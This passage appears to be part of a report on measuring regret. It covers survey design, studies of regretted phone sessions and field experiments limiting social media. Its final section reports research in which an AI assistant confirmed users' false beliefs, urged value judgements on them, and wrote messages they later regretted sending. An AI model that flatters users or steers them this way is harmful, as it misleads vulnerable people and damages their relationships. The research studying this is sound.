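Players had predicted their judgements fairly accurately (5.13) but overestimated their feelings (3.31). In a second experiment, Buchanan and colleagues asked people to imagine losing and write about either their feelings or their thoughts. Those who wrote about feelings then predicted an overall regret of 4.66, compared with 3.82 for those who wrote about thoughts. People who actually lost reported 3.34. The experiment tested predictions, so a follow-up survey might be less sensitive to such a small change in the instructions.

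Neither half measured how well people had played. Switching doors wins twice as often as staying, but players who switched and lost regretted it about as much as players who stayed and lost. Only 14 of the 99 players switched, so the study could have missed a real difference in regret.

Researchers also have to specify what the feelings are about. Buchanan and colleagues mention the objection that in many studies of predicted emotion, participants predict their feelings about an event but later report how they feel in general. They avoided this by asking about "this situation" both times. If an app asks "How are you feeling?" the day after a session, the answer may mostly reflect how the user's day is going.

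### When to ask

Suppose a student revises with an AI tutor on Monday for an exam on Friday. The developer could ask her about the session at four different times.

On Monday evening, as the session ends, she remembers it well and is likely to answer because she already has the app open. She can say whether the explanations were clear. But she doesn't know whether she has learned anything, and the last few minutes will strongly influence her answer.

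By Tuesday she knows how she slept and can try a problem without the tutor. She has also had time to get over any irritation with it. But she may have forgotten the details, and she still doesn't know how the exam will go.

She can't address what the developer most wants to know until her exam results arrive. By then, outcome bias may affect her answer, and her mark also depended on which questions came up.

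After six months, a student may know whether passing the exam led to anything. By then she might have accepted a bad mark, or be unable to separate one evening's revision from everything else she did that term. She may also have deleted the app, in which case the developer can't ask her.

The PhenX Toolkit advises researchers to ask about regret once people can reflect on the effects of their decision. This is difficult when one survey covers many decisions. Becerra-Perez and colleagues telephoned every patient after two weeks, and some of those with the most regret had decided to wait for a referral to a specialist. They may have grown tired of waiting before they could find out whether the specialist could help.

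The toolkit also warns that the Decision Regret Scale is suited to a single decision and poorly suited to an ongoing process such as a treatment plan. Spending an hour on a video app every night is more like an ongoing process. To get a clear answer, the company could ask about one named evening or about the decision to keep the app installed.

### Asking the same person twice

Suppose 20% of users say they regret a session when it ends, and 20% say so a month later. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps everyone who regretted it at first came to approve of it while a different 20% began to regret it. A company that asks different people each time can't tell which happened.

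Asking the same people twice solves this, and researchers have done so with the Decision Regret Scale. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* describes three trials in which women with cancer who had made fertility decisions completed the scale after about a month and again after six or twelve months.

Some changes in regret scores will be noise. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) compared patients' scores on two occasions and found an agreement of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. If the scale is about as steady elsewhere, and scores vary as much as they did among the Canadian patients, one person's score could easily change by 20 points even if they hadn't changed their mind. The average change among several hundred people would be much more precise.

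The first question might also affect the second answer, because people may try to be consistent or start thinking about a session they would otherwise have forgotten. A company can check this by randomly choosing some users to answer both times and others only the second time. If about as many people in each group reply the second time but the two groups' answers differ, the first question probably had an effect.

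When someone changes their mind, it helps to show them their first answer and ask what changed. "I got the job" and "I'd forgotten how boring it was" both explain a change, but only the first gives new information about what the session led to.

### The users who don't reply

Suppose a company sends a survey to 1,000 users. 200 reply, and 30 of them say they regret using the product. That is 15% of the replies. If we assume nothing about the 800 people who didn't reply, anywhere from none to all of them might regret it, so the share among all users is between

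30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%

and

(30 + 800) ÷ 1,000 = 83%

This range is 80 percentage points wide because 80% of the people surveyed didn't answer. Sending the survey to a million users wouldn't narrow it if only a fifth of them replied. If 800 of the original 1,000 had replied, and 15% of those 800 had expressed regret, the range would be 12% to 32%.

Few people would take the extremes seriously, but the company needs a reason to rule them out. It might assume that people who didn't reply are between half and twice as likely to have regrets as those who did. The range then narrows to 9% to 27%, which is much more useful but depends on an assumption the survey can't test. Contented users may not bother to answer, and the unhappiest may have left.

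A better approach is to choose 100 of the 800 at random and try much harder to reach them, by telephoning or paying them. Suppose 80 of these people answer and 20 express regret. Between 20 and 40 of the 100 have regrets, depending on the 20 who don't answer. Applying those shares to all 800 gives between 160 and 320 people, and adding the original 30 puts the overall figure between 19% and 35%. A sample of 100 adds some sampling error, but the result suggests that 15% was too low.

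### A model questionnaire

A service can avoid many of these problems by asking separately about the outcome, the decision and the alternative. When someone has followed an AI assistant's advice and the consequences are likely to be known, the service should send them the following questions.

| Subject | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happened after you followed the advice? | The user's own words, or "too early to say" |
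| Outcome | How well did things turn out for you? | Very badly to very well |
| Decision | Given what you knew then, how sensible was it to follow the advice? | Not at all sensible to very sensible |
| Alternative | What would you probably have done otherwise? | The user's own words, or "don't know" |
| Alternative | How would that have turned out, compared with what happened? | Much worse to much better, or "can't tell" |
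| Feeling | How much does this bother you now? | 0 (not at all) to 10 (a great deal) |

None of the questions has agree-or-disagree answers, which removes the easiest opportunity for agreement bias. The user names an alternative before judging the advice, so she compares the advice with something she might have done rather than with an ideal. The service can also ask half of its users about the decision before asking about the outcome, to see whether the order changes their answers.

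After a bad outcome, it also helps to ask people whether things would have gone better if they had chosen differently or if events had taken a different course, as the *Regret and disappointment scale* (2008) does. Someone who picks the second answer is describing bad luck more than a bad choice.

A service would have to test these questions on its own users before relying on the answers. The questions also can't remove outcome bias, though showing people the original advice next to the question about the decision might reduce it.

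With these questions, the woman whose washing machine repair failed could say that the repair turned out badly, that trying it was sensible given an 80% chance of success, and that she would otherwise have bought a new machine and saved £120. The developer would learn that the advice left her worse off without concluding that it should stop recommending repairs.

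## Observational studies of regretted phone and social media use

Researchers who want to know which phone sessions people regret usually ask one or two questions and repeat them many times. People are unlikely to answer six questions every time they put down their phone, because they use it so often. In one study, people opened just four apps an average of 90 times a day.

### Asking about everyday sessions

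*Reflect, not Regret* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2021) followed 29 young Android users in South Korea for a week. The study's software recorded which parts of Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk each person used. After some sessions, it showed participants a timeline of what they had just done and asked them to select every part they regretted. Participants regretted at least part of 26.5% of these sessions, but the whole session in only about 11%.

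The share for all their sessions is probably lower. The software spread its questions across short, medium and long sessions, which overrepresented long ones, and people probably regret those more.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, paid 17 US adults $200 each to let an app take screenshots every five seconds during some of their phone sessions. When participants opened an app, they said why. Starting at 8 p.m., they reviewed the day's screenshots and rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session". The language model GPT-4o then sorted 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by what the person was doing. In a test, its labels matched the researchers' about 79% of the time.

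*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 people, mostly undergraduates, who wore a smartwatch for a week while an app logged their phone use. When participants closed a social media app, they received a notification with questions about how much they regretted the session, how meaningful it was, and whether they had spent more or less time than intended.

| | People | Sessions rated | When they answered | How they reported regret |
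|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 29 | 4,069 | Within five minutes | Selected the parts they regretted |
| Guo and colleagues | 17 | 3,946 | From 8 p.m., with screenshots | Scale from 1 to 7 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 21 | 1,445 | Within an hour | Scale from 1 to 7 |

Guo and colleagues waited until the evening partly because they thought people might need time to work out whether they regretted something. None of the three teams reports asking people to rate the same session both immediately and later, so their results can't show whether waiting makes the answers better.

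### Planned time and actual time

The main finding of Ahmed and colleagues' 2026 study is that people regret losing control of their time more than spending it. Participants compared the time they had spent with the time they had intended to spend, from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). This difference, which the study calls the intention–usage gap, had a correlation of 0.48 with regret, compared with 0.20 for the logged length of the session.

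They then compared statistical models of regret. In a model with only the gap, a rise of one standard deviation (about 1.4 points) was associated with 0.76 points more regret. In a model with only duration, a rise of one standard deviation (about 13 minutes) was associated with 0.36 points more. In a model with both, the figure for the gap hardly changed, at 0.72, but the figure for duration halved to 0.18.

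Suppose a woman plans to watch videos for 30 minutes and does so, while a man opens the same app for five minutes and also stays for 30. She rates her gap as 4, the middle of the scale, and he rates his as 7. The model with both measures predicts that his regret will be higher than hers by about

3 × 0.72 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 1.6 points

If she plans a full hour the next day and keeps to it, the model predicts that her regret will rise by only about

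30 × 0.18 ÷ 13.4 ≈ 0.4 points

So the man's 25 unplanned minutes matter about four times as much as the woman's 30 extra planned ones.

Duration still predicts regret slightly in this model, and Guo and colleagues also found that it predicted regret after accounting for people's purposes and activities. The model may also underestimate duration's importance. People overrun by staying longer, so much of the effect of a long session could come through the gap, and the model excludes that part by holding the gap constant. A timer that closed the man's app after five minutes would both shorten his session and remove his gap.

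A more serious problem is that participants reported what they had intended after the session, in the same short survey as their regret. Someone annoyed that she watched so many videos may conclude that she can't have meant to. People also probably didn't plan a length for most of these sessions, half of which lasted less than 90 seconds.

Zheng and Choe (2026), in *To Stop or Not to Stop*, avoided this problem by asking 37 people, while they were using their phones, to rate from 1 to 10 whether they should stop or continue. The software then recorded how much longer they stayed. Zheng and Choe treat use as problematic when people want to stop but carry on, so their measure doesn't depend on regret. A better test of the 2026 finding would combine the two methods by asking people how long they plan to stay, recording how long they stay, and asking about regret later.

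Guo and colleagues asked people beforehand about their purpose, but not about how much time they planned to spend. Participants most regretted sessions they had begun with no specific goal, followed by sessions begun to browse social media. They least regretted opening an app to get something done.

Regret seemed to depend much more on why people opened a social media app than on whether they drifted from that purpose. It averaged 2.87 when they came to communicate and did only that, 3.02 when they came to communicate but also did something else, and 3.95 when they came to browse. However, Guo and colleagues counted a session as drifting if even one screenshot showed anything except direct messaging, such as an advertisement. The 90 drifting sessions may therefore have included many in which the person hardly strayed, which would make drifting look less regrettable than it is.

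### Recommended posts and messages from friends

Cho and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both found that people's regret depended on which part of an app they used. People seldom regretted messaging or searching, but were more likely to regret viewing posts, especially posts an algorithm had chosen for them. Guo and colleagues found about as much regret over reading comments, and an intermediate level over viewing posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

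Interviews in the Korean study suggest several reasons for regret. Some people kept checking a feed they had seen minutes earlier and regretted it because there was nothing new. Others opened Instagram to search for something and noticed the recommended posts on the same page. People also kept watching short videos because one more never seemed to take long. One student described starting a single video before bed and then staying up late.

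The studies agree less about whole apps. In Korea, people regretted at least part of 42% of Instagram sessions but only 22% of YouTube sessions. In the 2026 study, YouTube had the highest average regret of any app. Guo and colleagues found no reliable difference between apps after accounting for what people did in the app, why they opened it and how long they stayed. A company would therefore learn more by asking users about recommended videos and messages separately than about its app as a whole.

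These comparisons don't show that recommendations cause the regret. People may turn to recommended videos when they are tired or avoiding work, and might have regretted whatever they did then. A company could test this by randomly turning recommendations off for some users and comparing how much each group regrets its sessions.

### Sleep, work and other alternatives

The Korean students often explained their regrets by saying they could have been studying, sleeping or talking to the people they were eating with. Several participants in the 2026 study most regretted using social media to put off a task, and some knew at the time that they were avoiding the task.

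Ahmed and colleagues tested whether people regret sessions more when they compete with sleep or work. Regret was 0.3 points higher at night after accounting for session length, though the plausible range ran from almost nothing to nearly 0.6. They defined night as midnight to 10 a.m., which included people scrolling in bed after waking up, so some of the extra regret may be about a wasted morning rather than lost sleep.

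The evidence about work is weaker. Regret was 0.18 points higher when people came to social media straight from a "productivity" app, but the plausible range, from −0.09 to 0.42, includes zero. The category is also broad, covering the phone's camera and photo gallery as well as email and calendars.

Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022), in *I Wish I Had*, asked 67 people, mostly students, to imagine that they had just spent a certain length of time on their phones and regretted it, and to say what they would have preferred to do. In 29 answers about sessions under five minutes, participants still said there was nothing to regret. None said this about sessions over half an hour. Because the questions differed only in the length of the session, they may have encouraged participants to think that length mattered.

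For the longest sessions, participants typically said they would "very likely" have preferred each of eight kinds of activity, including exercise, work, chores and seeing people. They could not have done all eight in the same half hour. Someone who compares half an hour of scrolling with the best of the eight will regret it more than if she compares it with what she would have done instead, which might have been watching television.

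### Predicting regret before a session

An app could make more use of regret if it could predict it. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model to predict, before each session began, whether the person would regret it more than their own typical session. The model used the smartwatch data and phone records, such as the time of day and recent screen time.

One test of such a model is how often it gives a higher score to a session with unusually high regret than to one without. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. When the model had learned from other sessions by the same person, it succeeded about 74% of the time, compared with 73% using phone records alone. For someone whose data it had never seen, it succeeded only about 56% of the time. Even with personal data, the model reached the 70% that the researchers considered acceptable for only 5 of the 19 people with usable watch data.

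The 74% may also be too high. The researchers divided each person's sessions at random between training and testing, so the model had often learned from other sessions on the same day. Its most useful inputs included the previous day's screen time and the day of the week, which would help it identify a day in the training data when the person had regretted many sessions. A fairer test would train the model on the first few days and test it on the rest.

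The researchers also defined high regret relative to each person's usual rating, so a session rated 2 could count as high regret for someone who rated most sessions 1. A rating that low hardly justifies interrupting them.

### Regretting what one has posted

Regretting a post is different from regretting an hour of scrolling, because the harm from a post usually depends on how other people react. Wang, Norcie and colleagues studied regretted posts in *I regretted the minute I pressed share* (2011), using interviews, diaries and surveys with 569 American Facebook users. People regretted posts that discussed sensitive topics, expressed strong feelings, or contained lies or secrets. Some had been angry or drunk when they posted, and others hadn't realised who would see the post. A few lost jobs or relationships as a result.

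In the Korean study, posting was among the things people regretted least. The two findings are compatible because Cho and colleagues asked within five minutes, before an employer or an ex-partner was likely to have seen anything. For posts, the later answer is therefore better informed, though it may reflect guilt about hurting a friend.

### Volunteers who reported YouTube videos

The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet issues, collected a much larger set of regrets for *YouTube Regrets* (2021). About 37,000 volunteers installed a browser extension for reporting videos they regretted watching and sent in 3,362 reports. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos.

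That percentage means little unless we know how much of the volunteers' viewing came from recommendations. If 71% of the videos they watched were recommended, they would have been no more likely to regret recommended videos than others. More usefully, Mozilla also reported that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for.

Even this comparison covers only people who chose to install the extension, many of whom probably already distrusted YouTube's recommendations. They also decided which videos to report. A user may not bother to report a dull evening of cooking videos, but may report a conspiracy theory because she thinks it is bad for other people. The reports give examples of what recommendations can lead to, but they can't show how often ordinary users regret what they watch or whether it harmed them.

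### Were people worse off for the sessions they regretted?

The three session studies had only 67 participants in total. Thousands of ratings make it easier to compare one person's sessions with each other, but they don't make a small group of volunteers more typical. Ahmed and colleagues recruited people who used social media for more than an hour or two a day, and Cho and colleagues required daily use of at least three of their four apps. Zheng and Choe recruited people who wanted to reduce excessive phone use, then left out five who nearly always said they should continue. Excluding those five was reasonable for studying unwanted use, but it removed the people who seemed most content.

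Larger studies have tended to measure things other than regret, such as how meaningful a session felt. Ahmed and colleagues cite an analysis of 86,402 app sessions by Lukoff and colleagues, which found that a session's length did not predict how meaningful it felt. People found sessions more meaningful when they had a purpose than when they opened an app out of habit. This fits the findings about regret, but people can find little meaning in a session without regretting it. In the 2026 study, regret and meaningfulness had a correlation of only −0.18, so a low regret rating is a poor guide to whether people thought the time was well spent.

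Asking people about regret so often may also cause some of it. Each evening, Guo and colleagues' participants looked through screenshots from that day and then had an average of about 33 sessions to rate. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a summary of their use could make people feel regret in the short run. Researchers could measure this effect by asking a randomly chosen group only on the last day.

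People may also say they regret scrolling because they have learned that they should. One of the Korean participants said there are parts of an app "that everyone knows are meaningless to use". If everyone believes this, people will report regretting those parts even when they enjoyed them and had nothing better to do. Researchers could show the same screenshots to strangers and ask how much the user ought to regret the session. If the strangers' ratings closely matched the user's, that regret might mostly reflect shared opinions about phones. Researchers could also ask people about half an hour of television or magazines, to see whether they judge phones more harshly than other idle entertainment.

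The intention–usage gap doesn't show whether people were worse off either. A desire theorist may think the gap matters in itself, because the man who stayed for 30 minutes didn't do what he had planned. But plans can be mistaken. If he had planned to use the app for five minutes and spent the other 25 comforting a friend on it, the gap would be the same, although the evening might have gone better than he planned. For a hedonist, the gap matters only if it affects how the man feels, then or later.

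None of the three studies tested whether people were worse off after sessions they regretted than after similar sessions they didn't regret. Ahmed and colleagues asked participants every evening about their sleep, stress and social life, but left these answers out of their models of regret. With enough nights of data, they could compare late sessions of the same length and check whether people slept worse after the regretted ones. But a bad day might have caused both the regret and the poor sleep, so researchers also need experiments that change how much people use their phones.

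## Field experiments that switch off or limit social media

In several experiments, economists have randomly assigned people to stay off a social media app for several weeks or to get help using it less.

### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation reduced their time online and left them more time for watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised and their well-being was higher.

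*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) gives the size of that last effect. People gave up about 60 minutes of Facebook a day and gained 0.09 standard deviations on an index of well-being. A gain that size would move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 54% of it. A June 2026 policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), puts the gain at roughly 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy.

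Being off Facebook also led people in the experiment to value it less. Economists can measure this value by asking how much money someone would need to go without an app for a time. The same people also used Facebook much less once they were free to return.

These are later judgements by people who have tried the alternative. The lower price could mean that people missed Facebook less than they had expected, in which case their first price was a mistake. Or a month away may have weakened the habit, so they wanted Facebook less without having learned anything about it. Someone who asks for $100 before the experiment and $90 after it still wants to be paid to give up Facebook, so her lower price doesn't show that she thinks she would be better off without it.

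*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports two larger experiments from the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Some people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the controls did so for only the first week. The extra five weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook gain seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram gain from women under 25, but this finding was exploratory and needs further testing.

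These effects are all small and in the same direction. They also come from the run-up to American elections, when a break from political posts may be unusually welcome.

### A bonus for using less, and limits people set themselves

The experiment in *Digital Addiction* let people decide which minutes to cut, whereas people in a deactivation study give up the whole app, including the parts they value. In spring 2020, the researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through advertisements that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time and answered four surveys at three-week intervals. The results cover 1,933 people, who at the start spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers call all of this social media use, although browsers accounted for much of it.

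A quarter of participants, chosen at random, could earn a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over a three-week period, up to $150. They learned about the bonus three weeks before the period began.

Separately, the researchers let a random 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Depending on their assigned version, participants could extend the limit immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. Setting a limit was optional and earned no reward.

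The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day (39%) while it lasted. People who had received it still spent 19 fewer minutes a day than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 fewer over the three weeks after that, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. The limits cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day (16%) over twelve weeks.

The researchers also asked people to predict their own use, offering a small reward for accuracy. Participants with neither the bonus nor the limits repeatedly underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day, even though each survey had just shown them their recent average. But people predicted that the bonus would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, which was nearly right. They seem to know themselves fairly well but to be slightly too optimistic about resisting temptation.

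### From 16% to 31%

The study's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The limits reduced use by just over half that amount, and the rest of the estimate comes from an economic model.

In the model, temptation causes self-control problems. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, and the model assumes that temptation accounted for exactly that amount.

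It then adds the effect of habit, using what happened after the bonus. During the paid weeks, use fell by 55.9 minutes a day. In the following three weeks it was still down by 19.2, so each minute cut earlier saved

19.2 ÷ 55.9 ≈ 0.34 minutes

in the next period. Three weeks later, use was down by 12.3 minutes. About 6.6 of these came from the lower use in the period just before (0.34 × 19.2), which leaves 5.7 to be explained by the paid weeks themselves, or about 0.10 for each minute cut. The effect therefore shrinks to about 30% of its size every three weeks. Adding up all the later periods gives

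0.34 + 0.10 + 0.03 + … ≈ 0.49

So if someone permanently uses an app for one minute less each day, the weaker habit eventually saves another 0.49 minutes. That reduction weakens the habit further, and the total comes to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or nearly 2 minutes. Applied to the effect of the limits, this gives

24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes

which is 31% of 153.

Half of the 48 minutes therefore depends on the assumption that habits respond to limits as they did to the bonus. The experiment gives a reason to doubt this. The model implies that the effect of the limits should have grown as habits weakened, reaching a reduction of about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks, but the actual reduction in the final week was 19 minutes. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that limits may affect habits differently from payments, or that people's motivation to use the limits may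 have fallen enough to hide the effect of weakening habits.

The result is also sensitive to how fast habits fade. The estimate that 30% of a habit survives each three-week period has a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 49%. Changing only that number moves the result from about 26% of use to about 49%.

Another assumption, that people ignore habit when they decide how much to use an app today, has better support. People who planned ahead would have cut down before the bonus began, to make the paid weeks easier, but participants reduced their use by only about 5 minutes a day in the period before the bonus, mostly at the start of that period. They had correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, so they knew about the habit but didn't act on it. A version of the model that lets people pay some attention to habit gives similar results.

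Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. People could often override their limits, so the limits may not have removed all the temptation. Most of the paper's alternative calculations give larger figures, as does weighting the sample to resemble the American population. The share is still about a third in the 2026 brief, though short video feeds have grown much more common since the data were collected. The figure the experiment measured directly is 16%.

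Participants also differ widely from the average. According to the brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

### Wishes, limits and well-being in the same people

Because the researchers asked the same people so many questions, their answers can be compared with what they did.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Said at the start that they used their phone too much | More than half |
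| Were moderately or very interested in setting limits | 23% |
| Set a limit low enough to restrict them, if offered limits | 89% |
| Still had such a limit in the last three weeks | 78% |
| Would give up money to keep the limits for three more weeks | 58% |
| Change in social media use because of the limits | −16% |
| Change in well-being because of the limits | +0.04 standard deviations |

People who wanted to use their phones less tended to set stricter limits and to put a higher value on keeping them. The bonus and the limits also improved a combined index of survey answers two to three times as much among people with an above-average wish to cut down, or above-average signs of addiction, as among the rest. So a person's complaint about her own use is evidence of whether using less will help her. But most of the index's questions are about addiction and unwanted use, so it partly measures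 whether the complaint went away.

The question about money is the closest thing in the experiment to retrospective endorsement. After three weeks with the limits, people would give up $4.20 on average to keep them for another three, and a fifth would give up more than $10. This is better evidence than a favourable answer with no money at stake, though the researchers carried out the choices of only five people, picked at random.

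The results agree more in direction than in amount. People who said they used their phones too much wanted to cut their use by 34% on average. The limits participants set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them, but social media use fell by 22 minutes. Afterwards, people with limits still wanted to cut their use, by only about 5 percentage points less than people without limits.

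Measured well-being changed least. The limits raised it by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The bonus raised it by 0.09, which is less likely to be due to chance, although the evidence is weaker after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Nearly all the improvement was in better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

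Both treatments did reduce the problems that people complain about. Participants were less likely to report losing sleep because of their phones or using them for longer than they intended, which was also the best predictor of regret in the studies of single sessions. A person can have fewer of these problems and still be about as satisfied with her life as before.

### Why the gains are smaller than the complaints

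One reason is that the minutes people wish they had back may not have cost them much. The experiment allows a rough estimate in dollars. A bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so it would take about $1.09 an hour to cut it by the 24.3 minutes that the model blames on temptation. By the standards people had beforehand, the first unplanned minute was almost worth having, and only the last fell short by the full $1.09 an hour. On average, then, the shortfall was half of that:

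½ × (24.3 ÷ 60) × $1.09 ≈ $0.22 a day

This comes to $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits. Someone could truthfully report spending 24 minutes too long on their phone every day and lose only 22 cents a day from it.

The brief estimates the loss at about $20 billion a year across 254 million American users. It also cites estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their American users. People can use something too much, and say so, and still be better off for having it.

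The calculation covers only what people would have chosen in advance. It leaves out how people felt during those minutes. It also leaves out effects that build up over years, which the researchers couldn't measure.

The effect of limiting social media also depends on what people do instead. People spent about half the time saved by the limits on other apps on the same phone, for which they had been less likely to set limits. The bonus caused no detectable switching of this kind. If people partly replace half an hour of Instagram with games, a survey of life satisfaction will have little change to detect.

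The experiments were also short. Three or even six weeks may be too little time to rebuild a friendship or finish a course, so longer trials could find larger gains. They could also find that the early gains fade.

### Other reasons for setting a limit

Nearly nine in ten people set a limit that restricted them. Only 5% had been using any app to limit their phone use when the study began, and the researchers left those people out. Part of the difference arose because the survey asked participants what limits they would like and then encouraged them to set those limits. Some may have set limits to be helpful, or because it was the next step in the survey. Allcott and colleagues think that offering the limits without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

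A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain why people kept their limits for six weeks after the last survey. It also fits poorly with their answers, since they could as easily have tried to please the researchers by reporting that they were happier. But it may explain some of the improvement on the addiction questions, where anyone could guess which answers the researchers wanted.

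A limit could also work without any struggle against temptation. The app warned people when they had five minutes left and again when they had one. Someone who had lost track of time might stop at that point, and the model would count her inattention as a self-control problem. Comparing the different versions of the limits could test this. If people mainly need a reminder, limits that they can override immediately should work nearly as well as the others. If the problem is a brief temptation, a two-minute delay should help much more. Allcott and colleagues are now studying these differences with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer.

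The volunteers were also unusual. More than 3 million people saw the advertisements, about 26,000 clicked on one, and fewer than 2,000 completed the study. Two thirds had been to college, compared with 30% of American adults. Before the treatments began, the researchers warned people that dropping out later could damage the study, and invited them to leave at that point. This kept later dropout to about 6%, but it favoured people who keep their promises. The study took place early in the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more.

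More recent work studies younger people. The brief mentions a forthcoming experiment by Joshi, Kaur and Song, in which digital wellness programmes reduced the signs of addiction that college students reported. It also cites studies from 2025 and 2026 suggesting that restricting phones in schools can improve pupils' well-being or results. Most of that evidence comes from comparing schools before and after a new rule rather than from random assignment, but a school rule has the advantage over the other treatments of applying to pupils and their friends at the same time.

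### Apps that people use but wish nobody had

In all the experiments with adults, people used social media less while most of their friends carried on as usual. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) argue that this comparison misses the harm to people who stay off social media. According to the brief's summary of their work, users seem to benefit when researchers consider each of them separately, but the benefit becomes a loss once researchers count that harm. When others use a platform, non-users miss invitations and jokes, so people join partly to avoid being left out, even though they may all wish the platform didn't exist.

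Consider a student whose whole year group uses an app. Compared with a world without it, being on the app costs her the equivalent of £10 a month in wasted time and worry. Being the only one off it would cost her £50 a month in missed company. Her benefit from using it, compared with leaving alone, is

−£10 − (−£50) = £40

and compared with nobody having it,

−£10 − £0 = −£10

She would need £40 a month to leave by herself but would pay £10 a month to have the app disappear.

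If the company asks whether she regrets using the app, she will correctly say no, because her only other choice was worse. She has no self-control problem either, so she won't set a limit. An experiment that paid only her to deactivate would make her worse off, and researchers might take this as evidence that the app is good for students. A researcher could find the harm only by asking whether she would prefer that nobody had the app, or by switching it off for the whole year group.

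The same problem can make it harder for individuals to control their own use. If one student stays on the app longer than she meant to, her friends have more to look at and more to miss, so they stay longer too, and habit then keeps them there. The 31% estimate leaves out this effect because the model treats each person's use as separate from everyone else's.

Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age fourteen. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same school and grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

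## AI assistants: immediate ratings, later regret and training on hindsight

The experiments with Facebook and Instagram compared what people said about an app with how they fared when they used it less. Companies that make AI assistants usually have only the text of a conversation and perhaps a thumbs-up, which the user may give before finding out whether the help was good. Occasionally a user returns to the same conversation and describes what happened next, so researchers can compare ratings from before and after the consequences.

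### What users of Claude rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their values. For example, an assistant might confirm a man's suspicion that his colleagues are spying on him, tell a woman that her partner is toxic and she must leave, or write a message that a user sends word for word to her ex-boyfriend.

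To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and graded each risk from none to severe. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk to beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to actions. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%. Some conversations graded as risky may have done no harm, since someone can ask for help with a difficult message and be right to send it.

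The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared the thumbs-up rate in risky conversations with the rate in the whole sample. They also looked for signs that the risk had become real, such as a user saying he had sent the message.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up, compared with all rated conversations |
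|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk to beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher |
| User seemed to have acted against their own values | Much lower |
| User seemed to have adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs | Much lower |
| User seemed to have adopted a false belief | Higher |

The pattern for risky conversations was similar across topics, so it doesn't arise only because people rate talk about relationships more generously than help with code.

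People in the second row had often sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude wrote or coached them through. Some came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their low ratings are less informative than they look, because Sharma and colleagues often identified these cases by the user's regret. Someone who has just complained that the assistant made him do something stupid is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The result shows that users who voice regret also give poor ratings, but not how many of the people who sent such messages came to regret them.

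### Users who went on believing

Users who adopted false beliefs are the hardest for a company to help. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 conversations in which users came to believe, for instance, that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Many seemed to act on these beliefs by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements. The consequences included lost money, legal trouble and isolation. Most of these users expressed no regret and said they still held the beliefs.

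A company could wait to learn whether a message was badly judged, since the user who sends it finds out how the recipient reacts. Waiting may not help with a false belief, because the user will judge the consequences by that belief. If a man thinks his family is plotting against him, he may count losing touch with them as a benefit of the conversation. He resembles the man in the first section whose chatbot agreed with his complaints about his brother. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which talking to a flattering AI about a real conflict made people less willing to repair the relationship.

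In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 720) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% (about 270) showed signs of an action against the user's values. The researchers looked for different signs in each case, so these numbers don't establish which problem is more common. But a company that searched only for regret could miss many of the conversations in which users adopted false beliefs.

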